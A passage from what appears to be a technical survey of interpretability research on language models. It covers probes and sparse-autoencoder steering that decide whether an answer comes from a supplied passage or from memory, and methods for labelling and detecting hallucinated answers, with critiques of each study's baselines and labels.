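It is 0 for the first vector and 1 for the second. The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Kurtosis is high when a few entries lie much farther from the average than the rest.

By all three measures, Llama-3-8B's hidden states at layers 20 to 30 were more concentrated when the model followed the passage than when it answered from memory. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern from layer 17, and the pattern also appeared on Macnoise and ConflictQA. The attention and MLP outputs did not show it. The norms ‖x‖₁ and ‖x‖₂ also did not differ noticeably when plotted separately. Because the Hoyer measure depends only on the ratio of these norms, its difference must come from shifts too small to stand out in either norm alone.

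Zhao and colleagues do not establish what causes their result, but familiarity may play a role. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that a model's last hidden states are more concentrated for conflicting contexts than for truthful ones (by about 0.04 on the Hoyer measure), and attributes this to unfamiliar input. Zhao and colleagues compared only prompts with conflicts, so the presence of a conflict can't explain their result. The obscurity of the subject might explain it, if models follow the text more often on obscure subjects.

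Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation, though. Using the same prompts, Zhao and colleagues artificially pushed Llama-3-8B at layer 15 towards either the passage or its memory. From layer 19 onwards, the hidden states became more concentrated when the push was towards the passage and less concentrated when it was towards memory. This pattern appears several layers after the model's choice of source is easiest to detect, so it looks more like a consequence of the choice than its cause.

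### Changing the source by editing activations

SpARE provides causal evidence, which a probe can't. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. For Llama-3-8B, the autoencoder turns the 4,096 entries of a hidden state h into 131,072 feature activations z, most of them zero. A decoder g turns these back into an approximation of h. Researchers hope that each feature represents a single concept, so that they can edit one without changing the others.

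In the SpARE paper, Zhao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on prompts with conflicts and separate the cases where it followed the passage from those where it followed its memory.
2. They compute the mutual information between each feature and the source, which measures how much the feature's activation reveals about which source the model used, and keep the top-ranked features.
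3. They call a feature a context feature if it is more active on average when the model follows the passage, and a memory feature otherwise. Its average activation in the matching cases becomes its target value, z_C or z_M.
4. When the model reads a new prompt, they edit the hidden state at the last position. To steer towards memory, they take out context features and top up memory features:

z⁻ = min(z, z_C)

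z⁺ = max(z_M − z, 0)

h′ = h + α(g(z⁺) − g(z⁻))

If a context feature has an activation of 3 and a target value of 2, the edit subtracts 2. If a memory feature has an activation of 0.5 and a target value of 2, the edit adds 1.5. The constant α scales the whole change. For Llama-3-8B, SpARE sets α to 2 and edits layers 13 to 16. To steer towards the passage instead, SpARE swaps the roles of the two kinds of feature.

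The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the one Zhao and colleagues were steering towards:

| Data set and desired answer | Llama-3-8B, unsteered | Llama-3-8B, steered | Gemma-2-9B, unsteered | Gemma-2-9B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, memory | 26.6 | 47.5 | 26.3 | 44.1 |
| NQ-Swap, passage | 42.7 | 77.7 | 46.0 | 73.8 |
| Macnoise, memory | 19.0 | 30.7 | 17.1 | 35.5 |
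| Macnoise, passage | 69.4 | 92.2 | 59.3 | 88.0 |

The question and the passage stayed the same, so the activations in these layers influence which source the model uses. The experiment doesn't establish that the model relies on the direction found by the source probe, because SpARE selects its features separately. In one ablation, Zhao and colleagues removed features without adding any, and the model never gave either answer. They take this as a sign that the removal worked, but damaging the model's ability to answer at all would produce the same result.

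Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that most of SpARE's features contribute little. They steered Gemma-2-9B with one feature at a time, and in some cases a single feature changed more answers than the whole set. The most useful feature in layer 30 ranked fairly low on mutual information. A feature can therefore reliably indicate which source the model is using but have little influence over that choice. Probes have the same limitation, because a model may not use the information a probe can decode.

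Their own method keeps features that many other relevant features activate. With only eight of them, it switched 79.3% of Gemma-2-9B's memory answers on NQ-Swap to the passage's answer, compared with 69.5% for SpARE. On prompts without a conflict, accuracy fell from 100% without steering to 99.2% with the eight features and 76.8% with SpARE.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) give further evidence in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* that an answer's source depends on something simple. Their prompts contain a false statement ("The capital of France is London"), a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to answer only from it. They fine-tuned models to obey the instruction, then searched for activations that reversed the answer when copied from one version of the prompt to the other. In each of three model families, they found a single direction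 in a single layer that controls whether the model answers from memory or from the context. The same direction worked in models of that family without the fine-tuning, and on prompts with no instruction. Both versions of the prompt have the same question and passage, so the subject's fame can't explain this result. It is the strongest reason to think that source probes could be detecting something the model uses, although nobody has checked whether the probes' directions match this one.

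Steering models towards memory has been harder than steering them towards the passage. SpARE's gains were smaller in that direction, and Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found a similar imbalance with a simpler method. They averaged the hidden states separately for relevant and irrelevant contexts, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the model's activations. A multiple of 3 was enough to make models copy from the context. Restoring recall took a multiple of 30 in the other direction, worked only at the tokens of the false object, and made the models' output less fluent. On PopQA, this second intervention raised Gemma-2-2B's share of remembered answers from near zero to 66%, but a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, reached only 25%.

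### AttriWiki

In all of these probing studies, the prompt holds one answer and the model's memory another. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such data mix up where an answer came from with how the model resolves a contradiction. A probe trained on them might learn signs of conflict, such as a weak memory being overridden by the prompt, that are missing from ordinary prompts. Their data set, AttriWiki, avoids conflicts by making only one source available at a time.

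They began with 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had GPT-4o-mini pick up to three names from each, leaving out numbers and dates. They then tested whether the model under study (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B) could produce each name without reading it. There were three tests:

- A dialogue in which Alice describes the person or thing but can't recall the name, and Bob supplies it.
- A direct question, such as who was king of England during the Battle of Evesham.
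- The passage itself, cut off just before the name first appears.

A name counts as known if the model produces it, or a close synonym, in any of the three. This rule deliberately errs towards "known" because if a name the model knew ended up in the unknown group, the model could answer from memory in an example labeled as answered from the text.

GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the passages. For a known name, it deleted every mention, so that the model had to recall the name from memory. For an unknown name, it kept the name and deleted a different one, so that both classes contained edited text and could not be told apart by the editing alone. It then added an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. A passage on *Frankenstein*, for example, would lose every mention of Mary Shelley and end with "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named". This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples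 per model.

While the model completed the sentence, Brink and colleagues stored its hidden states at the first token it generated and at the last token of the name it wrote.

They trained three classifiers. The simplest, Final-LR, is logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state. Layer-LR first blends the hidden states h_ℓ of all the layers into one vector, using weights that it learns together with the rest of the probe:

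h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ, with α = softmax(θ)

p = sigmoid(w·h̄ + b)

Softmax turns the learned numbers θ into positive weights that add up to 1, so a layer that helps the classification gets a larger share. Layer-MLP replaces softmax with sparsemax, which can give a layer a weight of exactly zero, and passes the blend through 64 hidden units:

p = sigmoid(w₂·GELU(W₁h̄) + b)

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Examples from the same Wikipedia article never appeared in both the training and the test data. The macro-F1 scores on the test data were:

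| Model | Position | Final-LR | Layer-LR | Layer-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | First generated token | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.922 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | End of name | 0.854 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Mistral-7B | First generated token | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.933 |
| Mistral-7B | End of name | 0.904 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | First generated token | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | End of name | 0.867 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

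Blending the layers helped much more than adding hidden units. In Llama-3.1-8B, the learned weights for the first generated token peaked at layer 16, the same layer where Zhao and colleagues' source probe peaked in Llama-3-8B.

### What the AttriWiki probe could be detecting

Leaving out conflicts gives a probe two new shortcuts. The memory class contains only names familiar to the model, and the text class only unfamiliar ones, so a probe could do well by detecting familiarity. This may partly explain why scores are higher at the end of the name, where the hidden state represents the name most fully. The classes also differ in whether the answer appears in the passage, which a probe could detect instead.

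Brink and colleagues trained two classifiers on the text alone to test how much the wording of the passages reveals. One used counts of words and word pairs, the other used vectors from a pretrained text encoder, and both reached a macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.67. The passages for known names use broader vocabulary, such as countries and nationalities, so the wording carries some information, but far less than the probe picks up.

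A tougher baseline would be to search the passage for the model's answer. On AttriWiki this should be right nearly every time, because the names are present in one class and deleted in the other. Brink and colleagues report no such comparison, and it matters for the transfer results as well. They tested Layer-LR, without retraining, on SQuAD questions that the model could answer only with the passage, and on WebQuestions, which has no passages:

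| Model | SQuAD (all text) | WebQuestions (all memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.977 | 0.955 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.996 | 0.991 |

Each data set has only one class, so a probe that always gave the same label would score 100% on one and zero on the other. High accuracy on both data sets rules out such a probe. But a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would also score well on both, and so would a text search for correct answers.

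The third transfer test used Tighidet and colleagues' setting, with planted false statements of a kind absent from the AttriWiki probe's training data. The probe's macro-F1 on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.771, against 0.640 for Tighidet and colleagues' method at its best layer. The scores were 0.806 and 0.745 on Mistral-7B, and 0.793 and 0.757 on Qwen2.5-7B. Brink and colleagues conclude that training without conflicts is preferable, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of training because the two probes also use different inputs. The AttriWiki probe uses all layers at the first generated token, while Tighidet and colleagues' probe uses one layer at the last token of the prompt. The model has usually begun to write the name by the first generated token, which makes the AttriWiki probe's task easier.

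The new probe was weak on facts about companies and their products, which AttriWiki hardly covers. For Mistral-7B, its macro-F1 on these facts was 0.369, compared with 0.333 for always giving the same label on balanced data. For Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.633, below the older method's 0.762.

### Three harder cases

Brink and colleagues built three variants of SQuAD to separate these explanations, all run with Layer-LR at the first generated token.

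In the first variant, they paired questions that the model could answer from memory with random, irrelevant passages. The probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it isn't just detecting that the prompt contains a passage.

The second variant used a decoy, an unrelated passage that contains the correct answer word for word. A text search would attribute these answers to the passage. On Llama-3.1-8B, Layer-LR's accuracy dropped to 0.724 and Layer-MLP's to 0.541. Both probes evidently respond to the answer's presence in the prompt, Layer-MLP much more so, even though it had done slightly better on AttriWiki itself. Some of the probes' apparent errors may be correct classifications, though, because the model might really have copied the answer from the decoy. Brink and colleagues also did not verify that every decoy passage was irrelevant.

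In the third variant, the model knew the answer and also had the proper passage. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the text. A probe that only detected whether the model had stored a fact would have attributed them to memory, so the result rules out that explanation. Brink and colleagues also conclude from this that models overwhelmingly use the text when they have both sources. That is harder to establish, because a probe that responded to the answer's presence in the passage would produce the same figure, and there are no true labels to check the probe's attributions against.

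Such labels are also hard to get. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that knowledge in the weights can mask the effect of a passage. If a researcher deletes the passage and the model gives the same answer from memory, the passage seems to have contributed nothing, even if the model had been reading from it. Putting a different answer in the passage would distinguish the two sources, but it would also create a conflict between them, which AttriWiki was designed to avoid.

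In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran models with and without a Wikipedia passage and measured how far the passage moved the hidden state along a chosen direction in each layer. A classifier using these shifts could distinguish passages that the model had probably seen in training from newer ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached only 0.55 to 0.60. But having seen a passage only makes recall possible, and Yu and colleagues state that their method doesn't certify which source an individual answer came from.

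### Wrong source, wrong answer

A source probe would be useful in practice if using the wrong source led to mistakes. Brink and colleagues tested this on SQuAD in two situations. In one, the model had memorized the answer but was given an irrelevant passage. In the other, it had not memorized the answer but was given the right passage. They compared error rates between cases where the probe's attribution matched the source that held the answer and cases where it didn't.

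Mismatches were associated with more errors in both situations. Answers that the probe attributed to the irrelevant passage were wrong up to about 70% more often than those it attributed to memory. When the model needed the text, answers attributed to memory were wrong about 30% more often than those attributed to the text. These increases are relative, so if 20% of answers from the right source were wrong, a 70% increase would bring that to 34%.

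Using the wrong source may not be what causes the wrong answers, because a hard question could make both more likely. Many answers were also wrong even though the model used the right source. A model can misread a relevant passage or recall something false. When it recalls something false, even a perfect source probe will label the answer "memory" and give no warning of the error.

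## Detecting factual errors in answers from memory

In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) asked Falcon-40B which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297. The model answered Robert the Bruce, but the correct answer is William Wallace. Detecting such an error requires a probe trained on hundreds or thousands of answers labeled true or false.

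### Labelling short answers

Question-answering data sets come with short reference answers, so the easiest way to label an answer is to compare its text with the reference. Snyder and two colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference, ignoring capital letters. All three then graded 100 of Falcon-40B's answers to trivia questions by hand, and their majority vote agreed with the rule on 98. The rule wrongly rejected an answer that mentioned "the girdle of Hippolyte" because the reference was "Magical Girdle". It also wrongly accepted an answer that only repeated the question, which asked which prime minister was the 1st Earl of Stockton, because "Earl of Stockton" was one of the reference answers.

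Many studies use ROUGE-L to decide whether an answer is correct. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, computes precision and recall from its length, and combines them into an F1 score. An answer that scores below a threshold, often 0.3, counts as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows how this method mislabels answers. A model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written replied with a 12-word sentence ending in "1813", which was the reference. One word in 12 matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes as correct.

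Errors in ROUGE labels favour some detectors over others. Long answers get low ROUGE scores whether or not they are true. For Mistral-7B's answers to Natural Questions, length alone predicted the ROUGE labels with an AUROC of 0.934, but it predicted a model judge's labels with an AUROC of only 0.634. A probe trained on ROUGE labels could therefore do well just by predicting how long the answer will be.

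A model judge receives the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is a hallucination. Its decisions can depend heavily on how the prompt defines a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared seven judges with human labels for 900 answers. The first prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support. By that definition, if the reference for the colour of the sky is "Blue", the answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination. GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers with this prompt, including 144 of the 147 that the human annotator had accepted. A second prompt, which told it to flag only contradictions and false details, reduced these false alarms to 40, but the judge then missed 17 hallucinations. Not every judge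 is so sensitive to the wording, as Claude Opus 4.7 made 46 errors with the first prompt and 44 with the second.

Human graders also make mistakes. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 271 of the 300 answers that both labeled. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had three people check sentences written by a model, and the three agreed almost 98% of the time. But all three marked a sentence saying that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine per day as false, and Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

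Researchers need a separate rule for labeling refusals. Janiak and colleagues count a reply such as "I don't have enough information" as a hallucination, whereas *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations across models, groups abstentions with correct answers. In one of Janiak and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions, so the choice of rule would determine more than a fifth of the labels.

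### Own answers and supplied answers

Studies also differ in where the answers come from. Some have the probed model generate its own answers, grade them, and train the probe to detect when the model is making an error or about to make one. Others have the model only read answers from a data set, usually half of them true and half false.

Supplied answers are convenient because their labels are known in advance, but many of the false ones are errors the model would never make. A model that knows the capital of France will probably process "Berlin" differently from "Paris", and a probe could detect that difference. The model's own errors tend to occur where it has stored a wrong answer or none, so the difference may be missing.

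In an early study using supplied statements, Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. For most topics, they made a false sentence, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", by taking a true one from a table of facts and inserting a value from another row. They fed each sentence to OPT-6.7B or Llama-2-7B and trained a small neural network on the hidden state at the last token. To prevent the network from learning facts about a particular topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

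At the best layer, the classifiers averaged 71% accuracy for OPT and 83% for Llama-2, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for Llama-2 ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% with sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller text encoder, so the wording alone probably does not explain the result.

They also tested the OPT probes on sentences that OPT had written itself. They gave the model a true statement, had it write the next one, and kept the 245 results that made a factual claim. Accuracy dropped to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and AUROC was 0.66 to 0.76. At layer 20, the best layer for supplied statements, accuracy fell from 71% to 60%. Part of the problem was the threshold, because the probes classified about 70% of these sentences as true when only 48.6% were. Choosing a threshold on some of the new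 sentences raised accuracy on the rest to between 65% and 71%.

The drop may have causes besides who wrote the sentences. Most of the training sentences followed fixed patterns, while OPT's were more varied and, like the one about Lima, sometimes only partly true or false. Still, the result shows that a probe's accuracy on supplied statements can be a poor guide to how well it detects the model's own errors.

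### Predicting an error before the answer begins

Snyder and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on the models' own answers. They took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and three groups of 7,379 to 10,000 questions each from T-REx, a collection of facts stored as triples. These groups asked for capitals, the founders of organisations and people's birthplaces. Two sizes each of OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon answered the questions closed-book, using greedy decoding. Accuracy varied widely. For example, Falcon-40B correctly answered 67% of the TriviaQA questions but only 6% of the birthplace questions.

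For each question, they recorded four kinds of data at the first generated token, which here means the point where the model has processed the whole question but has not yet produced any of its answer:

- **Softmax probabilities:** the probability of every token in the vocabulary being the first token of the answer. Snyder and colleagues expected these to be more spread out before a hallucination.
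- **Integrated gradients:** an estimate of how much each token of the question contributes to the probability of the first answer token. In one correct answer, about the island where the resort town of Sliema lies, most of the weight fell on "town" and "island".
- **Attention activations:** values from the attention block of the last layer.
- **Fully connected activations:** values from the MLP block of the last layer.

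Integrated gradients works by scaling the question's token embeddings x up from zero and adding up the gradient of the output probability p along the way:

IG(x) = x · ∫₀¹ ∇p(αx) dα

The product here is entry by entry. Snyder and colleagues approximated the integral in 50 steps and then reduced each token's vector to a single number, its length.

They trained a separate classifier for each kind of input, using 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. For three of the inputs, the classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Integrated gradients gives one number per token, so its length varies with the question, and they used a recurrent network for it instead. The table shows the range of AUROC over the six models:

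| Input | TriviaQA | Three T-REx groups, separately | All four sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.48–0.62 | 0.34–0.68 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Softmax probabilities | 0.60–0.71 | 0.59–0.72 | 0.62–0.72 |
| Attention activations | 0.65–0.71 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.71–0.79 |
| Fully connected activations | 0.64–0.74 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.71–0.82 |

Integrated gradients was often no better than guessing. The internal activations did best overall, but on TriviaQA they sometimes barely beat the output probabilities. For OpenLLaMA-13B, the fully connected activations scored 0.72 and the softmax probabilities 0.71. A classifier given all four inputs did no better than the best single inputs.

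The highest score, 0.82 for Falcon-40B on the combined data, is less impressive than it looks because a classifier could do well by recognising which set a question came from. Falcon was wrong on 94% of the birthplaces but only 33% of the trivia questions. Ranking questions by set alone, with birthplaces as most likely to be wrong, then founders, capitals and trivia, would give an AUROC of about 0.77 if the combined test data had the same proportions as the four sets. Within each set, the classifier may also have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Snyder and colleagues do not report a prompt-only baseline to test this.

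They compared their method with SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree. SelfCheckGPT scored only 0.43 to 0.58. The main comparison used a sampling temperature of 0.1, at which repeated answers differ very little, but raising the temperature to 1 for Falcon-7B did not improve its score.

### Why a newline can carry the signal

The first token of the answer was nearly always a newline. Snyder and colleagues report 96% in one passage and 99.5% in another, which excludes Falcon's answers on birthplaces. The classifiers therefore could not have relied on the first word of the answer, yet they predicted errors better than chance.

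This is possible because the model's activations contain much more information than its choice of the next token. The model can predict a newline after two different questions while producing very different activation vectors, each with thousands of entries. It may also have begun to retrieve the answer at this position, since later tokens can use what it computes at earlier ones.

Because decoding was greedy, the question and the model's weights determined the whole answer, including whether it would be wrong. This explains why an error can in principle be predicted before the model generates the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that a small classifier can do so from one vector.

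The classifier runs before the model has written an answer, so it cannot be checking a written answer against a stored fact. It may be detecting that the model has failed to retrieve anything, or only that the question mentions an obscure person. Either signal would be useful as a warning without being a representation of truth.

### Near-perfect scores on supplied answers

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports much higher scores with supplied answers. The study used quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which store each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, so that the experiments could run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. It tested the models on four data sets of up to 400 items each. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, and each question appears once with the correct answer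 and once with a wrong one. HaluEval-QA pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones written by a language model. FEVER contains claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. The fourth, a synthetic set, contains simple facts such as capitals and chemical symbols.

Aiersilan ran each prompt and answer through the model together, recorded the hidden state at the answer's last token, and trained a linear probe on it. The comparison included two methods based on sampling. Self-consistency generates five answers to a question and measures how well they agree, while INSIDE generates ten and measures how far apart their hidden states are. The table gives the range of AUROC over the three models, using the best layer for the probe:

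| Data set | Linear probe | Sampling methods |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.541 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.425–0.527 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 |

The sampling methods could hardly have done better, because they generate new answers from the prompt alone and do not use the answer being evaluated. If a method gives a TruthfulQA question an uncertainty score of 0.8, that score applies to both the correct and the wrong answer supplied with the question. True and false answers therefore have the same distribution of scores across the data set, so the AUROC is 0.5 even if the method measures the model's uncertainty perfectly. The actual AUROCs differ slightly from 0.5, probably because of randomness in the sampling. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and does not treat the result as a general weakness of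 sampling methods.

Aiersilan's probe scores and those of Snyder and colleagues also measure different abilities. Snyder and colleagues' classifiers predicted, before the answer began, whether the model would get the question wrong. Aiersilan's probes classified finished answers, which the model could often identify as false. The difference between scores of roughly 0.7 and more than 0.9 is therefore not evidence that newer models or probes are better at detecting hallucinations.

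Some of Aiersilan's scores may also reflect shortcuts. On HaluEval-QA, the spread of attention in the first layer separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on relevant evidence, since the prompts include a supporting passage. But the first layer has done very little processing, so its attention may reflect something simpler, such as the length of the answer or its overlap with the passage. Janiak and colleagues found that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer than its correct ones. Because the prompts include these passages, HaluEval-QA also doesn't test answering from memory.

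The perfect scores on synthetic facts could also be explained by the same facts appearing in both the training and test data. The set has 400 items but draws on only 78 facts, each giving one true and one false item, so facts must recur in some form. Aiersilan balanced the training and test data by label but describes no step to keep the same fact out of both. The test portions were also small, at about 80 items. The TruthfulQA and FEVER results are more informative, but they also lack a comparison with a classifier that uses only the text.

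The study shows that a linear probe can work well on the activations of a quantized model. Aiersilan did not run the same models at full precision, so the results don't show how much quantization reduces accuracy.

### Predicting the model's uncertainty instead

Labels for truth are costly and, as the grading errors show, often noisy. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid them by training probes to predict how uncertain the model is. They measure uncertainty with semantic entropy, a method developed by Farquhar, Kossen and others. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates how evenly they are spread over the groups:

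H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to the same group, since each implies the other. Suppose a model answers the question about the guardian of Scotland ten times, giving Robert the Bruce seven times, William Wallace twice and Edward I once. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so H = 0.80. For ten answers, H ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when they all have different meanings.

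Sampling ten answers for every question makes this expensive. Kossen and colleagues therefore do it only for the training data:

1. The model gives one answer to each question by greedy decoding, and they store the hidden state at the last token of either the question or the answer.
2. The model generates ten more answers at a temperature of 1. A second language model decides which of them have the same meaning, and this gives the semantic entropy.
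3. They divide the questions into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group.
4. They train a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state.

For step 3, they choose the threshold that minimises the total squared distance between the entropy values and their group averages. With values of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0, a threshold between 0.3 and 1.6 gives group averages of 0.15 and 1.8 and a total of 0.125, which is better than the 1.58 from separating only the 0 from the rest. These steps don't require the right answer to any question, and once trained, the probe needs only a single hidden state.

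Kossen and colleagues tested five models, from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini to Llama-3-70B, on questions from four data sets without supporting passages. For short answers, the probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95 in the later layers. They did almost as well at the last token of the question as at the end of the answer, which again means that much of the signal is present before the model writes anything. However, some of the highest scores came from BioASQ, a biomedical data set. Many of its questions are yes-no questions, which allow few different answers, and Kossen and colleagues think recognising this format explains much of the result for Llama-2-7B.

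One experiment makes it less likely that the probe only recognises types of question. Giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted uncertainty also fell, although its training data had no such passages. The probe might still have been responding to the presence of any passage, since there was no comparison with irrelevant passages.

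They then used the same probes to detect wrong answers, and compared them with accuracy probes, which learn directly from correctness labels. On the data sets used for training, the two performed about equally, with the entropy probes' average AUROC ranging from 2.0 points lower to 2.8 points higher, depending on the model (a point is 0.01). On other data sets, the entropy probes were better by 2.2 to 10.5 points. The paper is inconsistent about this second test. According to a figure caption, each probe was trained on all the other data sets, but according to the appendix, it was trained on only one.

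Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to decode because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts. Label noise could also have hurt the accuracy probes, whose training labels for short answers were based on word overlap. But noise from word overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the entropy probes also beat the accuracy probes by 6.2 points for Llama-3-70B, where a GPT-4-class model graded the answers.

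In this study, methods that sampled ten answers per question did better than either kind of probe. Aiersilan found the opposite. The results differ because the task here was to detect errors in the model's own answers, for which uncertainty about the question is relevant.

Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats consistently, and a probe trained on it will miss them too. If the model gives the same wrong answer, "Robert the Bruce", ten times out of ten, its entropy is zero. Using labels from a model judge, Janiak and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77 over three data sets, depending on the model and prompt. A probe that imitated it perfectly would score the same. The average length of the sampled answers, a far simpler measure, reached 0.65 to 0.72.

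*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. This narrows the compute advantage of semantic entropy probes and could also reduce the compute needed to produce their training labels. *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds these probes into a detector for retrieval-augmented answers. The paper reports that using a probe loses about 10% in precision compared with calculating the entropy directly.

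## Detecting unsupported claims in summaries and long answers

One label is enough for a trivia answer because the answer is usually right or wrong as a whole. But a three-paragraph biography can contain a correct birthplace and an invented university. If the whole biography is labeled a hallucination because of one invented detail, the label doesn't show which sentence contains the error, and a probe trained on such labels must infer which few words were responsible.

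RAGTruth contains almost 18,000 responses that six language models wrote from source texts. Human annotators marked every stretch of text that the source contradicts or does not support. At least one such stretch appears in 34.9% of the test responses (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026, *Grounding Probes*), but only 5.6% of the words in the data set lie inside one (Itkin, 2026, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*).

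### Answer, span and token labels

Suppose a passage reads "The town library opened in 1931. It became a museum in 1988", and a model summarises it as "The library opened in 1931 and became a concert hall in 1988". If each word is one token, the labels are:

| Level | Labels for the summary |
|---|---|
| Answer | Unsupported |
| Span | "1931" and "1988" supported, "a concert hall" unsupported |
| Token | 1 for "a", "concert" and "hall", 0 for the other nine words |

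Some studies also distinguish the start of a hallucination from the rest of it. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, use three tags: "begin" for the first token of an unsupported span ("a" in the example), "inside" for its other tokens, and "outside" for everything else. Annotators tend to mark stretches of characters rather than whole words, so researchers need a rule for words that are partly inside a span. Itkin counts a word as hallucinated if more than half of it is inside a span.

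A detector can also score whole claims. Fact-checking systems such as SAFE and FActScore rewrite a text as a list of short claims and look for evidence on each. According to Gupta and Buscaldi, the factuality probes of Han and colleagues (2025) also produce one score per claim. Scoring claims can catch errors that can't be traced to a single word, but a rewritten claim no longer lines up with the original tokens, and a system can't extract it until the model has finished the sentence.

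### Entity labels from web search

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, wanted to flag invented details while the model was still writing. They therefore labeled entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations, which have clear boundaries in the text. They built their data as follows:

1. The probed models wrote long answers to prompts from LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual questions, and from a new set about ten times as large. The new prompts covered specialist topics, biographies, court cases and requests for references. The prompts also asked for as many specific details as possible.
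2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, picked out the entities and labeled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinations.
3. They discarded any span that did not match the answer word for word, because the annotating model occasionally made up text that the answer did not contain.
4. Each token inside a span received the span's label, and each token outside all spans received 0.

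Annotation cost about $0.70 per answer. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a larger test, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia text. The annotator found 80.6% of them and also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. It correctly labeled every altered span it picked out, so it missed errors only by failing to pick out their spans. These misses do some harm in training because step 4 labels the false tokens 0.

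Many errors also involve more than a single entity. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year both exist, but the election may not have happened. The annotator sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases. Half of the spans had five tokens or fewer, while a tenth had 13 or more.

### Training on the strongest token in a span

The simpler of their two detectors is a logistic regression on each token's hidden state about 95% of the way through the layers (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). It runs during generation and gives token i a score p_i.

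Copying a span's label to all its tokens creates a problem. In the span "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong, yet ordinary cross-entropy would also penalise the probe for giving "born" a low score. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i over tokens i in span s)

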